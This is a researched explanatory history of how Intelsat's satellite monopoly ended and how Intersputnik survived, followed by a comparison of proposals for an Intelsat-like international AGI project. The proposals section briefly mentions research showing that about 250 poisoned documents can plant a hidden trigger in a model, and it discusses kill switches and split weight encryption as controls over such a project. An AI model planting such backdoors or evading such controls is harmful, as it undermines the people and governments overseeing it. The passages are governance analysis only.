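Intelsat's monopoly ended mainly because of its own members. European and Arab governments built regional satellite systems, the United States licensed private competitors, and telephone companies that had invested in Intelsat laid fibre-optic cables. Intersputnik, which linked only 13 countries in 1984, took little of Intelsat's traffic. But it continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 2026 it still had about two dozen members.

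### Symphonie

The first challenge to Intelsat's monopoly came from France and West Germany. After the interim agreements of 1964, both governments feared a world monopoly under American control, according to *Le programme Symphonie* (2014), a history by the French space agency CNES. Each country was designing its own communications satellite, and West Germany hoped to use its satellite to relay the 1972 Munich Olympics. In June 1967 they merged the two projects into Symphonie and agreed to split the costs and contracts equally. Belgium later took a 4 per cent share.

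Both countries belonged to Intelsat and had signed up to its single global system. They wanted Symphonie partly to strengthen their position within Intelsat. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) judged that they hoped to win more of Intelsat's contracts by showing that their firms could build satellites. Firms outside the United States had done none of the work on Early Bird and 6 per cent on Intelsat's third series, and were due to get between 28 and 37 per cent on the fourth.

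The sponsors at first described Symphonie as purely experimental, hoping this would qualify it for American technical help. Within months they were saying unofficially that it was the first stage of a working system. France wanted a "region" to include countries that shared a language, so that Symphonie could serve its former colonies in Africa. Supporters of the single system objected that governments could subsidise a regional rival and draw traffic away from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs.

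By December 1970 Intelsat's members had accepted regional systems in principle. The CIA attributed this to pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan. No Symphonie satellite had flown. The project's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from 1969 to 1973. The rule on equal contracts forced the managers to reshuffle the work several times. Even so, a plausible plan backed by two governments was enough to help change the treaty.

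Launching the satellite was harder. NASA's 1968 offer covered only an experimental satellite, and the project's directors took this as a refusal to launch any working system. They chose instead Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together. It failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973.

The directors then considered American and Soviet rockets. A Soviet launch would have helped two of Intelsat's founders build a rival system. The Soviet space agency was willing but could not launch before 1976, which was too late. CNES adds that the sponsors also had political reasons for dropping the idea.

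NASA sent its terms on 29 June 1973. Article XVI of the proposed contract required France and West Germany to commit that the Symphonie satellite was experimental and would not provide certain services, notably commercial ones. The French refused, while the Germans would have signed and tried to renegotiate later. After a year of talks, the governments dealt with the matter in diplomatic letters outside the contract, which NASA signed on 27 June 1974. France and West Germany still conceded most of the article's substance, confirming that Symphonie was experimental and agreeing to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put it into regular service.

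NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Each could carry two colour television channels or 1,200 telephone channels, and worked with smaller dishes than Intelsat's. France used them to demonstrate what a regional system could do, for example by broadcasting educational programmes to Africa. By the time the programme ended in 1984, 34 countries had used the satellites. The programme had successfully made the case for regional systems, but it had not become a commercial competitor.

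### Whether Symphonie led to Ariane

Ariane, the rocket that ended Europe's dependence on American launches, is often described as Europe's response to NASA's launch terms. In Jones's *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (2026), Marco Aliberti of the European Space Policy Institute says that the United States would launch Symphonie only if Europe agreed not to use it commercially, and that European governments decided they had no choice but to build their own rocket.

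The dispute over NASA's terms could have hardened opinion in favour of Ariane, but it cannot have started the project. European ministers agreed in principle to develop Ariane on 31 July 1973, at the meeting that also agreed to set up the European Space Agency. Hansard's *Space technology discussions* gives the date in a British minister's answer to Parliament. NASA had sent its terms only 32 days earlier, and the dispute lasted another eleven months.

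France had also wanted its own rocket for years. European countries had been working together on rockets since the early 1960s, and France had built a launch site in French Guiana. According to a history published by ESA, the French worried that joining NASA's post-Apollo programme would "crowd out" their plans for an independent launcher.

The case for American influence is stronger if it includes the whole dispute over launches. The State Department followed NASA's 1968 condition with a stricter reading of Intelsat's treaty in early 1971. In June 1972 the department refused to support a European system that also served North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. That October President Nixon announced a general launch policy, which the Europeans took to mean that Intelsat's supposedly non-binding recommendations would bind them in practice.

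*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reported in 1971 that the Europeans would not give up their own rocket without launch assurances for regional satellites. Around the end of that year, the European space organisation ESRO decided to prefer European rockets if they cost no more than 125 per cent of the price of foreign ones. The limit would not apply if the United States refused a launch.

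This suggests that firm American assurances could have weakened support for Ariane outside France. Britain had argued since 1966 for buying American launches, and West Germany was more interested in working with NASA. But France might have gone ahead with fewer partners, since it paid for more than 60 per cent of Ariane's development. American policy probably helped France win over other governments, and Symphonie was their best-known example of that policy.

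Ariane first flew in December 1979, and within about a decade it was carrying most of the world's commercial satellites. The United States could no longer enforce its reading of Intelsat's treaty by withholding rockets.

### Domestic and regional systems

According to Forethought, Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Domestic systems threatened it least, because it had been set up mainly for international traffic. But Intelsat also leased spare capacity to countries for domestic use, which governments with their own satellites did not need.

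Indonesia's Palapa system began as a domestic network and became a regional one. Indonesia has thousands of islands, and linking them by cable would have been slow and expensive. It bought its first satellites from Hughes, the American company that had built Early Bird, and NASA launched one in 1976. The satellites could reach neighbouring countries, which later leased capacity on them.

Eutelsat was closer to what the Europeans had demanded in the 1969 negotiations. West European telecommunications authorities set it up in 1977 to carry telephone calls and television within Europe. Its first satellite went into orbit on an Ariane in June 1983, so it did not need an American launch. Members of the Arab League founded Arabsat in 1976. It launched its first satellite on an Ariane in February 1985 and its second on the American space shuttle four months later.

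| System | First satellite or cable in use | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Palapa | 1976 | Indonesia |
| Eutelsat | 1983 | West European telecommunications authorities |
| Arabsat | 1985 | Arab League states |
| PanAmSat | 1988 | A private American company |
| TAT-8 cable | 1988 | AT&T, British Telecom, France Télécom and others |

These regional systems competed with Intelsat without replacing it. A broadcaster could use Eutelsat to send a programme from Paris to Rome but still needed Intelsat to send it to Tokyo. Countries could therefore support a regional system and remain in Intelsat, as nearly all of them did.

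### Private competitors and fibre-optic cables

The United States had spent the 1960s defending a single system, but in the 1980s it began to license competitors on Intelsat's most valuable routes. In November 1984 President Ronald Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were required in the national interest. The following year the federal regulator required the new companies to go through Intelsat's consultation procedure and at first barred them from connecting to the public telephone network. The ban protected Intelsat's main business, telephone calls, but left television and private corporate networks open to competition.

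Attitudes to monopoly had also changed within the United States. The government had broken up AT&T in January 1984. Intelsat and COMSAT, once the alternative to an AT&T monopoly in space, now looked like monopolies themselves.

PanAmSat launched the first private international satellite on an Ariane rocket in June 1988. Orion and other companies followed in the 1990s and lobbied together against the privileges of intergovernmental satellite organisations and of COMSAT.

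Six months after PanAmSat's launch, TAT-8, the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, went into service. It could carry about 40,000 telephone calls at once, more than 160 times as many as Early Bird. It also avoided the delay of satellite calls, since a signal takes only about 0.03 seconds to travel from New York to London through glass fibre.

British Telecom and France Télécom, the British and French investors in Intelsat, also helped pay for the cable. They had little reason to route calls through Intelsat's satellites if their own cable was cheaper and sounded better. According to Forethought, Intelsat lost telephone traffic between fixed points to cables in the 1990s and turned to other services, especially in regions that cables did not reach.

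Cables probably did more damage than rival satellites, because telephone calls had been Intelsat's main business. Intelsat could have lost some traffic and survived as a smaller intergovernmental body. But in 1984 its largest member, the United States, had already decided that competition was in the national interest, which made Intelsat's legal privileges much harder to defend.

### Privatisation and sale

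Competition also upset Intelsat's pricing. Because Intelsat charged all users the same price, busy routes could help pay for quiet ones. Suppose a circuit cost $10 to provide across the Atlantic and $30 to a small African country, and Intelsat had three Atlantic circuits for every African one. The average cost would be $15. A competitor could then offer Atlantic circuits at $12. If Intelsat kept its price at $15, it would lose the traffic that paid for the African service. If it cut its price to $12, it would have to do so everywhere and would lose money overall.

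Malaysia had feared in 1969 that competition would leave poor countries to bear the cost. According to Forethought, competition in rich countries instead forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and because of the rule on equal charges, prices fell in poor countries too. The rule benefited poor countries while it lasted, but it gave rich countries less reason to keep supporting Intelsat and helped turn its largest investors against it.

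Forethought also points to the end of the Cold War, after which winning influence in developing countries mattered less to the United States. This helps explain why the United States pressed for full privatisation in the 1990s, but not why it licensed competitors in 1984, when relations with Moscow were very poor.

In 1998 Intelsat transferred five of its satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company, to reduce concern about its market power. Two years later Congress passed the ORBIT Act, threatening to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market if it did not privatise. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat became a private company. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee the company's duties to poorer countries.

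Intelsat changed hands several times. Four private equity firms bought it in 2005 for about $3 billion, and in 2006 it bought PanAmSat. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2020 with more than $15 billion of debt and emerged in February 2022 with about $7 billion of debt. On 17 July 2025 it became part of SES, a Luxembourg satellite company that already owned New Skies. The combined company had about 120 satellites.

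### Intersputnik's part in the change

None of the competitors in the table depended on Soviet satellites or launches. Intersputnik showed that a second international system could work alongside Intelsat, but Intelsat's members had already accepted regional systems in the 1971 treaty, and Eutelsat was a much larger precedent for European and American companies.

Intersputnik's small size may have played some part in ending Intelsat's monopoly. General O'Connell warned in 1968 that a looser policy would help the Soviet rival. That warning was much less persuasive by 1984, when splitting up the Western market was unlikely to send many customers to Moscow. This would have made it easier for the Reagan administration to allow competition, although the domestic campaign against monopolies is enough to explain the decision.

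### Intersputnik's reforms

Intersputnik lost its sponsor when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Russia took over the Soviet membership and the Soviet Union's duties as keeper of the treaty. Unified Germany had already inherited East Germany's place, and the Czech Republic later took Czechoslovakia's. The other former Soviet republics had to apply to join, and six had done so by August 1994.

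The former Soviet republics had a practical reason to join. In the Soviet period, most of their international calls went through a single Moscow exchange with limited capacity and long delays. Zhukov and Intersputnik's own legal expert, Veshchunov, wrote in 1994 that the organisation's main task was now to help these countries make direct connections abroad. It offered them satellite capacity and help in building earth stations, so that their calls could bypass Moscow.

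Intersputnik also began to copy the organisations it had once claimed to improve on. In March 1994 its members met in Warsaw and decided to rewrite its rules on the model of Intelsat and Inmarsat. Each government would keep one vote on the Board, but the Board would now deal mainly with general policy and long-term aims. Most business would go to a new 17-member Operations Committee, made up of the 13 largest investors and four members that the Board elected.

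Votes on this committee would depend on investment, with a limit of 25 per cent for any member. If the committee could not reach a consensus, a decision on an important matter would need the support of at least half the members voting, and those supporters would have to hold two-thirds of all the weighted votes. A member with 25 per cent would therefore need allies with a little over 8 per cent to block a decision.

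These rules resembled Inmarsat's more than Intelsat's, but they still used the kind of weighted voting that Moscow had condemned in 1964. The members adopted the amendments on 30 November 1996, at the Board's anniversary session in Moscow. The date appears in *Wypowiedzenie przez Rzeczpospolitą Polską Porozumienia o utworzeniu międzynarodowego systemu i organizacji łączności* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2025), the notice of Poland's withdrawal from the founding treaty, published in the country's official journal.

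In the mid-1990s, even inactive members had a financial reason to stay. Each member had to contribute 1 per cent of the organisation's capital, and more only if it used over 1 per cent of the satellite capacity. Every year the organisation distributed guaranteed profits equal to 14 per cent of its capital, in proportion to each member's share. At that rate, a member that never used a satellite would recover its contribution in just over seven years.

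Most of Intersputnik's customers were not members. By September 1994 more than 100 countries or companies used the system, including some in the United States, Britain, Japan and China. Intersputnik sold capacity at about world prices, with discounts for long leases. It still relied on Russian satellites but was looking for a way to get its own.

### Lockheed Martin and the orbital positions

In June 1997 Intersputnik formed a joint venture with Lockheed Martin, an American defence and aerospace company. Lockheed Martin could build satellites and raise money, and Intersputnik's most useful contribution was its rights to positions in geostationary orbit.

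These positions are valuable because satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other. If such satellites must be two degrees apart, or about 1,500 kilometres at that height, only 180 fit around the equator, and many of those positions are over empty ocean. Governments file claims to positions and frequencies with the ITU. A later applicant has to avoid interfering with an earlier one, so an early claim over a busy region is valuable. Governments pay no rent for a claim, but it lapses if nobody puts a satellite there within a set period.

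Intersputnik therefore had an asset it could lose unless it found satellites to use it. Lockheed Martin could enter the market without starting at the back of the queue. A Russian Proton rocket carried the venture's satellite, LMI-1, into orbit in September 1999.

A year later Lockheed Martin, Intersputnik's business partner, bought COMSAT, which was still Intelsat's largest investor and had managed it for the United States. In September 2006 Asia Broadcast Satellite, a new commercial operator, bought the joint venture. Intersputnik continued as an intergovernmental organisation that leased capacity to customers.

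### What Intersputnik operates now

Published descriptions of Intersputnik's present size disagree. The Bulgarian government's *International Organisation of Space Communications INTERSPUTNIK*, an undated web page, lists 18 geostationary satellites serving South America, Africa and Asia, and about 40 transponders in use in Europe. Another count gives 12 satellites and 41 transponders.

The difference may matter less than it seems to. Forty-one transponders on 12 satellites is an average of three to four each, while a single large communications satellite can carry more than 50. Intersputnik evidently uses part of the capacity on many satellites, most or all of which belong to others, so the number of satellites can change whenever it signs or ends a lease. Its total capacity is closer to that of an operator with one satellite than to that of SES, which has 120.

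The Bulgarian page also describes a Board, an Operations Committee and a Directorate, so the structure members planned in 1994 came into use.

### Members leaving after 2022

Intersputnik had 22 members in August 1994, and five more countries have joined since: Azerbaijan, Cambodia, India, Somalia and Ukraine. According to the usual membership lists, Germany and Poland have left, which leaves 25 members. That total includes the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Ukraine, which the same lists describe as leaving. Without those three, Intersputnik would be back to 22.

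| Founding member | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Russia is a member |
| Cuba, Hungary, Mongolia, Romania | Members |
| East Germany | Germany left on 24 July 2023 |
| Poland | Withdrew from both treaties in January 2025; exact end of membership unclear |
| Czechoslovakia | Czech Republic announced its withdrawal in February 2025 |
| Bulgaria | Announced its withdrawal on 18 December 2025 |

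Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted at least Poland to leave Intersputnik. Poland stopped cooperating with the organization after the invasion, according to Notes from Poland, an English-language news site. But Poland took almost three years to complete the legal steps. Parliament passed two withdrawal laws in December 2024, one for the founding treaty and one for a 1976 agreement on Intersputnik's legal privileges, and President Andrzej Duda signed the withdrawals on 30 January 2025.

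According to Dziennik Ustaw, the 1976 agreement ceased to apply to Poland on 12 August 2025, six months after Poland notified Russia. That date is usually given for the end of Poland's membership, but the founding treaty originally required a year's notice plus the rest of the financial year. If Poland gave notice under both treaties at the same time, that rule would keep it a member until 31 December 2026. The 1996 amendments may have shortened the wait.

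Ukraine's position is the least certain. Lists that show it as leaving give neither a date nor a legal act, unlike the lists for the other four countries. Ukraine may have stopped taking part without formally withdrawing, as Poland did between 2022 and 2025.

### Why Intersputnik outlived the Soviet bloc

The Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the bloc's military and economic organisations, both dissolved in 1991, when their members no longer wanted what they provided. Satellite communications were still useful, and after 1991 Intersputnik could sell them to anyone. It did not need its members to share an ideology or even to use its satellites.

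Intersputnik's assets would also have been hard to divide. Breaking up the organisation would have put its orbital claims at risk, and Russia, which supplied most of its satellites, had good reason to keep it going. It offered the newly independent republics a cheap route to international connections. Governments that got little from it could remain members by default, since membership cost almost nothing and leaving required legislation.

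This worked only while belonging to a Moscow-based organisation was politically harmless. By 2022, Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria had stayed for more than thirty years after communist rule ended, and all four were in NATO. Hungary and Romania, also in NATO, were still listed as members in 2026.

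## Proposals for a joint AI project on the Intelsat model

In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought published a report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar that proposed Intelsat's original design as a model for building advanced AI. Intelsat had by then been a private company for more than twenty years. Forethought followed the report in January 2026 with a detailed plan and a draft treaty. Under that plan, China could join and buy a large share, but it would not be a founder, and the founders could overrule it whenever they all agreed. Other writers have proposed letting China buy shares in an American company, or making it an equal partner from the start.

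### Why Intelsat and not the Manhattan Project or CERN

People usually compare a joint AI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think neither fits well, because they expect people to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commerce. By AGI they mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as capable people. Intelsat was a commercial venture that sold a service, paid its members a return and bought its satellites from competing companies. A joint AI project could likewise pay existing AI companies to develop its AI.

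Their main lesson comes from the American decision to share a system that the United States could have built alone. They argue that the country has even more to gain from partners in AI, because it relies on foreign researchers and chip-making equipment. The allies would get a say in a technology they might otherwise have to buy on American terms. They think Washington could again accept weighted voting, with special majorities for important decisions.

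Intelsat was also founded quickly, which MacAskill and Hadshar attribute to the small number of negotiators and the decision to leave the hardest questions for a second treaty. They think speed could matter even more for AI, since AGI might arrive within five years.

Another of their lessons is that founding a joint project is a chance to influence how the technology develops, as Intelsat did by using geostationary satellites instead of AT&T's design. A joint AI project could similarly pay for useful applications and ban dangerous ones. But COMSAT chose the geostationary design partly to save money, which weakens the example.

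MacAskill and Hadshar also cite Intersputnik as evidence that Intelsat achieved its aims, since the Soviet-led system "remained tiny" by comparison. This is reasonable evidence that the United States won the contest for developing countries, but much weaker evidence that a joint project can hold back a power outside it. Moscow already had its own national satellite network and, as they note, little incentive to build an international one. To gain a monopoly on AGI, a joint project would have to stop the rival's national programme, and Intersputnik's size doesn't show whether it could.

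### The differences they concede

MacAskill and Hadshar put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. They think the larger market could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be valuable. But governments paid for much of the early satellite research, and the American government controlled the rockets, whereas private companies lead AI development and own nearly all of the chips. Governments would therefore join an AI project late and with less expertise.

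The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in 1964. It cannot currently replace TSMC in Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, or ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. The Europeans who negotiated over Intelsat had nothing like this to withhold. Their successors could get a better deal but might take longer to agree to one.

The most serious difference is military. Armed forces built their own satellites and left Intelsat to civilians, but the same AGI system could run a business, plan a military campaign and design weapons. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the United States to be reluctant to share it. They suggest giving full access to a few founders and more limited access to later members. They say the founders could be only the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence.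 They acknowledge that including China could reduce the risk of a race or a war. The military uses of AGI give Washington a reason to keep China out and China a reason not to accept exclusion.

### Forethought's plan of January 2026

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes specific terms for such a project. It is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

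The plan's nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four that matter to the semiconductor supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Some of the smaller democracies would first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States, much as the Europeans bargained as a bloc in 1964. Other governments and large companies could join later.

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would refuse to include China. It leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join, even though Taiwan's chip industry is at least as important as any founder's. Taiwan could enter later under the name "Chinese Taipei". Intelsat's membership rule shut out several communist governments, whereas here the founders would make a concession to China over Taiwan's disputed status before China had agreed to anything.

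The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board.

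Votes would be proportional to equity. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually pass them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These would include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy it, whether to admit a country and how to amend the treaty.

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations outside the project without its approval and oversight. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought wants the project to have a large enough lead to slow down, or stop for a few months, when the work becomes dangerous.

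Several measures would protect the other founders against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

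A country that stayed outside could still benefit if it did no frontier training and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused these conditions, it would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought thinks the United States might accept the plan because it would keep most of the control while sharing the cost and securing its supply of chips. The allies could also apply pressure by threatening to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China or build their own "Airbus for AGI". Forethought admits that such threats seem far-fetched now, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe AGI is close.

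### China's votes

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If China joined and bought the whole 23 per cent, its share of the cost of one such run would be about $230 billion, or somewhat more if the paying members also had to cover the 10 per cent that the project gives away.

If every share carried a vote, the founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. They could pass any such decision if all nine agreed, even if China and all the countries in good standing voted against it with their combined 33 per cent.

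Under the draft treaty, however, companies and individuals could buy some of the 23 per cent but could not vote with it. The treaty does not make clear whether countries could vote with the reserved 10 per cent. Each non-voting share would increase the founders' proportion of the remaining votes. The table assumes that two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that members can cast.

| Who votes | United States | Other founders | China | Countries in good standing | All founders |
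|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone; China owns the 23 per cent | 52.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 67.0 |
| Founders and China only | 57.8 | 16.7 | 25.6 | – | 74.4 |
| Founders and countries in good standing; companies own the 23 per cent, or nobody has bought it yet | 67.5 | 19.5 | – | 13.0 | 87.0 |
| Founders only | 77.6 | 22.4 | – | – | 100 |

In the last two rows the United States has more than two-thirds of the vote by itself. The project might well start that way, because it would sell the 23 per cent in stages. The United States could then pass major decisions alone, which Forethought clearly does not intend. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need five of the other eight, but the draft treaty omits that rule.

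China's purchase would therefore limit American power without giving China a veto. It would also give China some influence whenever the founders disagreed. With every share voting, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' 15 per cent to reach two-thirds. If even one refused, Washington might turn to China, and the two would together have 75 per cent, enough under the draft treaty to overrule all eight American allies. The rule requiring two-thirds of the founders would take this chance away from China, because the United States would need its allies again.

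### The Soviet offer of 1964 compared

The plan would offer China much more voting power than Intelsat offered the Soviet Union, though its other terms are less generous. The Soviet share would have been about half of one per cent, while China could buy as large a share as the project had for sale.

| | Soviet Union and Intelsat, 1964 | China and Forethought's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the founders | No | No |
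| Largest possible share of the votes | 17 per cent, the limit for all newcomers together | 23 to 25.6 per cent |
| Could founders overrule it if they agreed? | Yes | Yes |
| Its national programme if it joined | Could continue | No frontier training without the project's approval |
| Use of the service if it stayed out | Open to non-members | Only if it did no frontier training |

The last two rows matter most. The Soviet Union could refuse membership, launch its own satellites and still use Intelsat as a customer, as it later did. China would have to give up frontier training even to be a customer. Membership would at least let it buy advanced chips, which the United States has tried to deny it. That might be a weaker incentive than it sounds, because Beijing has itself restricted chip purchases, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US government commission on China.

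China would also lack the founders' physical safeguards, since it would hold no part of the encrypted weights and have no access to the kill switches. The founders could agree among themselves to amend the treaty after China had dismantled its own programme, or to declare that a country that had stayed outside was no longer in good standing.

The prospect of a second treaty would be less reassuring than it was for the Europeans in 1964, who expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought's interim terms could last until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. By then the project might be far ahead of everyone else. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that a single project could become extremely powerful compared with the rest of the world if AI rapidly improved itself within it. A government that expected this would want safeguards in place before AGI arrived.

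### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests a way to include rivals without a new treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. In the version with a single American company, a rival such as China might be allowed to own up to 20 per cent. The American government could still block unsafe products and vet staff, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

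A fifth of the shares might bring very few votes, because the company could easily separate profit from control. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000, perhaps open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If one share in every hundred were special, those shares would carry 91 per cent of the votes. China could then own 20 per cent of the company in ordinary shares and have less than 2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread.

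Bostrom trusts property law more than treaties. Roosevelt promised Churchill that the United States and Britain would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the Second World War, but Congress ended the arrangement in 1946 with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Congress can also override a treaty with a later law, whereas the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, for property it takes. That protection could reassure a Norwegian pension fund, but it should reassure China less because, as Bostrom acknowledges, the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises.

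*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an overview on the discussion site LessWrong, reports the objection that even the American government may be unable to make a credible promise to investors. Bostrom replies that this makes his model less likely to be adopted but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country. Bonds are a weak comparison, because the United States would gain far more by taking over a company that had just built AGI than by refusing to pay its debts.

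The model's clearest advantage is speed. The overview estimates that governments could set it up in months, compared with years for an Intelsat-like project. It would also need less public money, and AI companies would probably prefer it to competing with a government-created project.

A shareholding in an American AI company would probably not stop China from building its own AI. Bostrom expects rivals to fear that the United States would keep the best systems for itself, and thinks owning shares might at most make them hurry less. He adds that an Intelsat-like project would have the same problem, citing Intersputnik as an example. He also suggests that China might be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental body than for an American company, though he considers either a remote possibility.

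### Proposals with China as a founder

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the most equal arrangement. They would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments put their AI funding into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

Goldstein and Salib start from the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy. The leading country could give its best model to the other and still have it, so neither would need to fall behind. But neither could be sure that the other was not keeping a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this as long as it remained the best in the world, because both governments would then know they had the best model.

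Goldstein and Salib would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because even with equal access to the model, a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies. This may be the hardest part for Washington to accept, after years of trying to limit China's supply of chips. Their plan also includes no inspections to detect a secret national project. It relies on the joint laboratory being too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

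Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that the joint project be the only legal developer of advanced AI. The United States and China could lead it with other countries, perhaps from a neutral place such as Singapore. Members would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations outside the project, a limit a thousand times lower than Forethought's, and would cut off chips to countries that refused to join. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this.

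China could also help found an agreement that does not involve building AI together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the most dangerous research and limit the size of training runs. In May 2026 OpenAI supported an American-led body, with China as a member, that would coordinate safety and standards, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

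### Whether to include China from the start

One argument for waiting to include China is speed, as it was with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Nine allies could probably agree on an AI project faster than ten governments including China. But a quick agreement would achieve less if China kept working on its own. Mahmood, in testimony to a congressional committee on China, estimated that Chinese frontier AI was about seven months behind America's. If the gap were still that size when the project paused, and China did not slow down, the project could pause for only about seven months before losing its lead.

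Forethought also prefers democracies because it expects them to compromise more and to demand checks on one another's power. It argues that few democratic leaders want to rule as dictators, so a group of democracies is safer than any one country. This is a good reason not to let China control the project, but it does not rule out China as one of ten founders. Unlocking the model's weights would then take seven founders, so neither China nor the United States could do it alone.

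The kill switches would need more care, since any founder able to use one alone could stop the project whenever it liked. Bostrom describes a way to prevent this, in which each government would use a secret key to send regular messages to the data centres, and the centres would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. With ten governments and a minimum of four messages, at least seven governments would have to stay silent to stop the work.

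Forethought concedes that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as better than leaving every decision to one country. The nine founders have roughly a tenth of the world's people, and adding China would raise that to about a quarter. A laboratory shared only by the United States and China would cover about a fifth, and would also leave out countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria.

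The strongest reason to include China is the danger of a race. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country falling behind might attack before its rival gained a permanent military advantage, and that racing would make both countries less careful about safety. Forethought hopes that the benefits for non-members would reduce this danger. But China would have to trust the founders to keep providing those benefits, and could not check for itself what it was getting. Lohn thinks Chinese officials have probably read American studies showing that 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. China would have less reason to fear such a trigger if it helped to train the model.

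Some evidence suggests that China would be interested in cooperation. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, has said that AI governance needs the participation of countries around the world. That statement is much weaker than an agreement to stop frontier training and join a project with an American majority.

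### The objection that shared projects leak

Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, although American export rules kept some military technology from the organisation. An AI project that copied this arrangement would give its methods to every country that joined. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint work on safety could expose sensitive technology or help a rival catch up.

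Adding members increases the risk of leaks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) makes this point about government AI safety institutes. If each government independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17 per cent with nine governments and 33 per cent with twenty. Bostrom adds that staff from many countries might have diplomatic protection, which would make spying harder to prevent.

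Forethought's encryption would help against the theft of stored weights, because a spy in one capital would find only a part. It would do less to protect researchers' ideas or a model in use, since a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including more countries may reduce security. They would invite as many countries as possible to join the ban on outside training but let only a few take part in the most advanced research. If China were not among those few, its position would be much the same as under Forethought's plan.

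Leaving China out would not end the risk either. Mahmood alleges that the Chinese state already backs a campaign to steal American AI technology, and exclusion would give it more reason to continue. Goldstein and Salib call leaks between rivals "a feature" because they help both countries advance together. That works only if both governments have given up trying to win. Otherwise a leak mostly helps whichever country is behind, and Chinese or American researchers could take what they learned to a secret project at home.

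The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, deals with the problem by giving up most of the secrecy. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries would publish their training methods and reach similar capabilities. Each government would hold kill switches for the other's new computing power. The two could also put new data centres in third countries, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

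## The American and Chinese AI groupings of 2025–2026

The United States and China have each gathered a group of countries around AI, but neither group jointly builds frontier AI (the most advanced models), which companies in the two countries still develop separately. The American-led group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and deals with supply chains for AI and semiconductors. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which dates from July 2026, deals with training, standards and access to AI. Unlike Intelsat and Intersputnik, neither group yet has a shared system for its members to own or use. But WAICO's founding treaty resembles Intersputnik's in several ways, and American officials have reportedly drafted a letter warning their partners not to join both groups.

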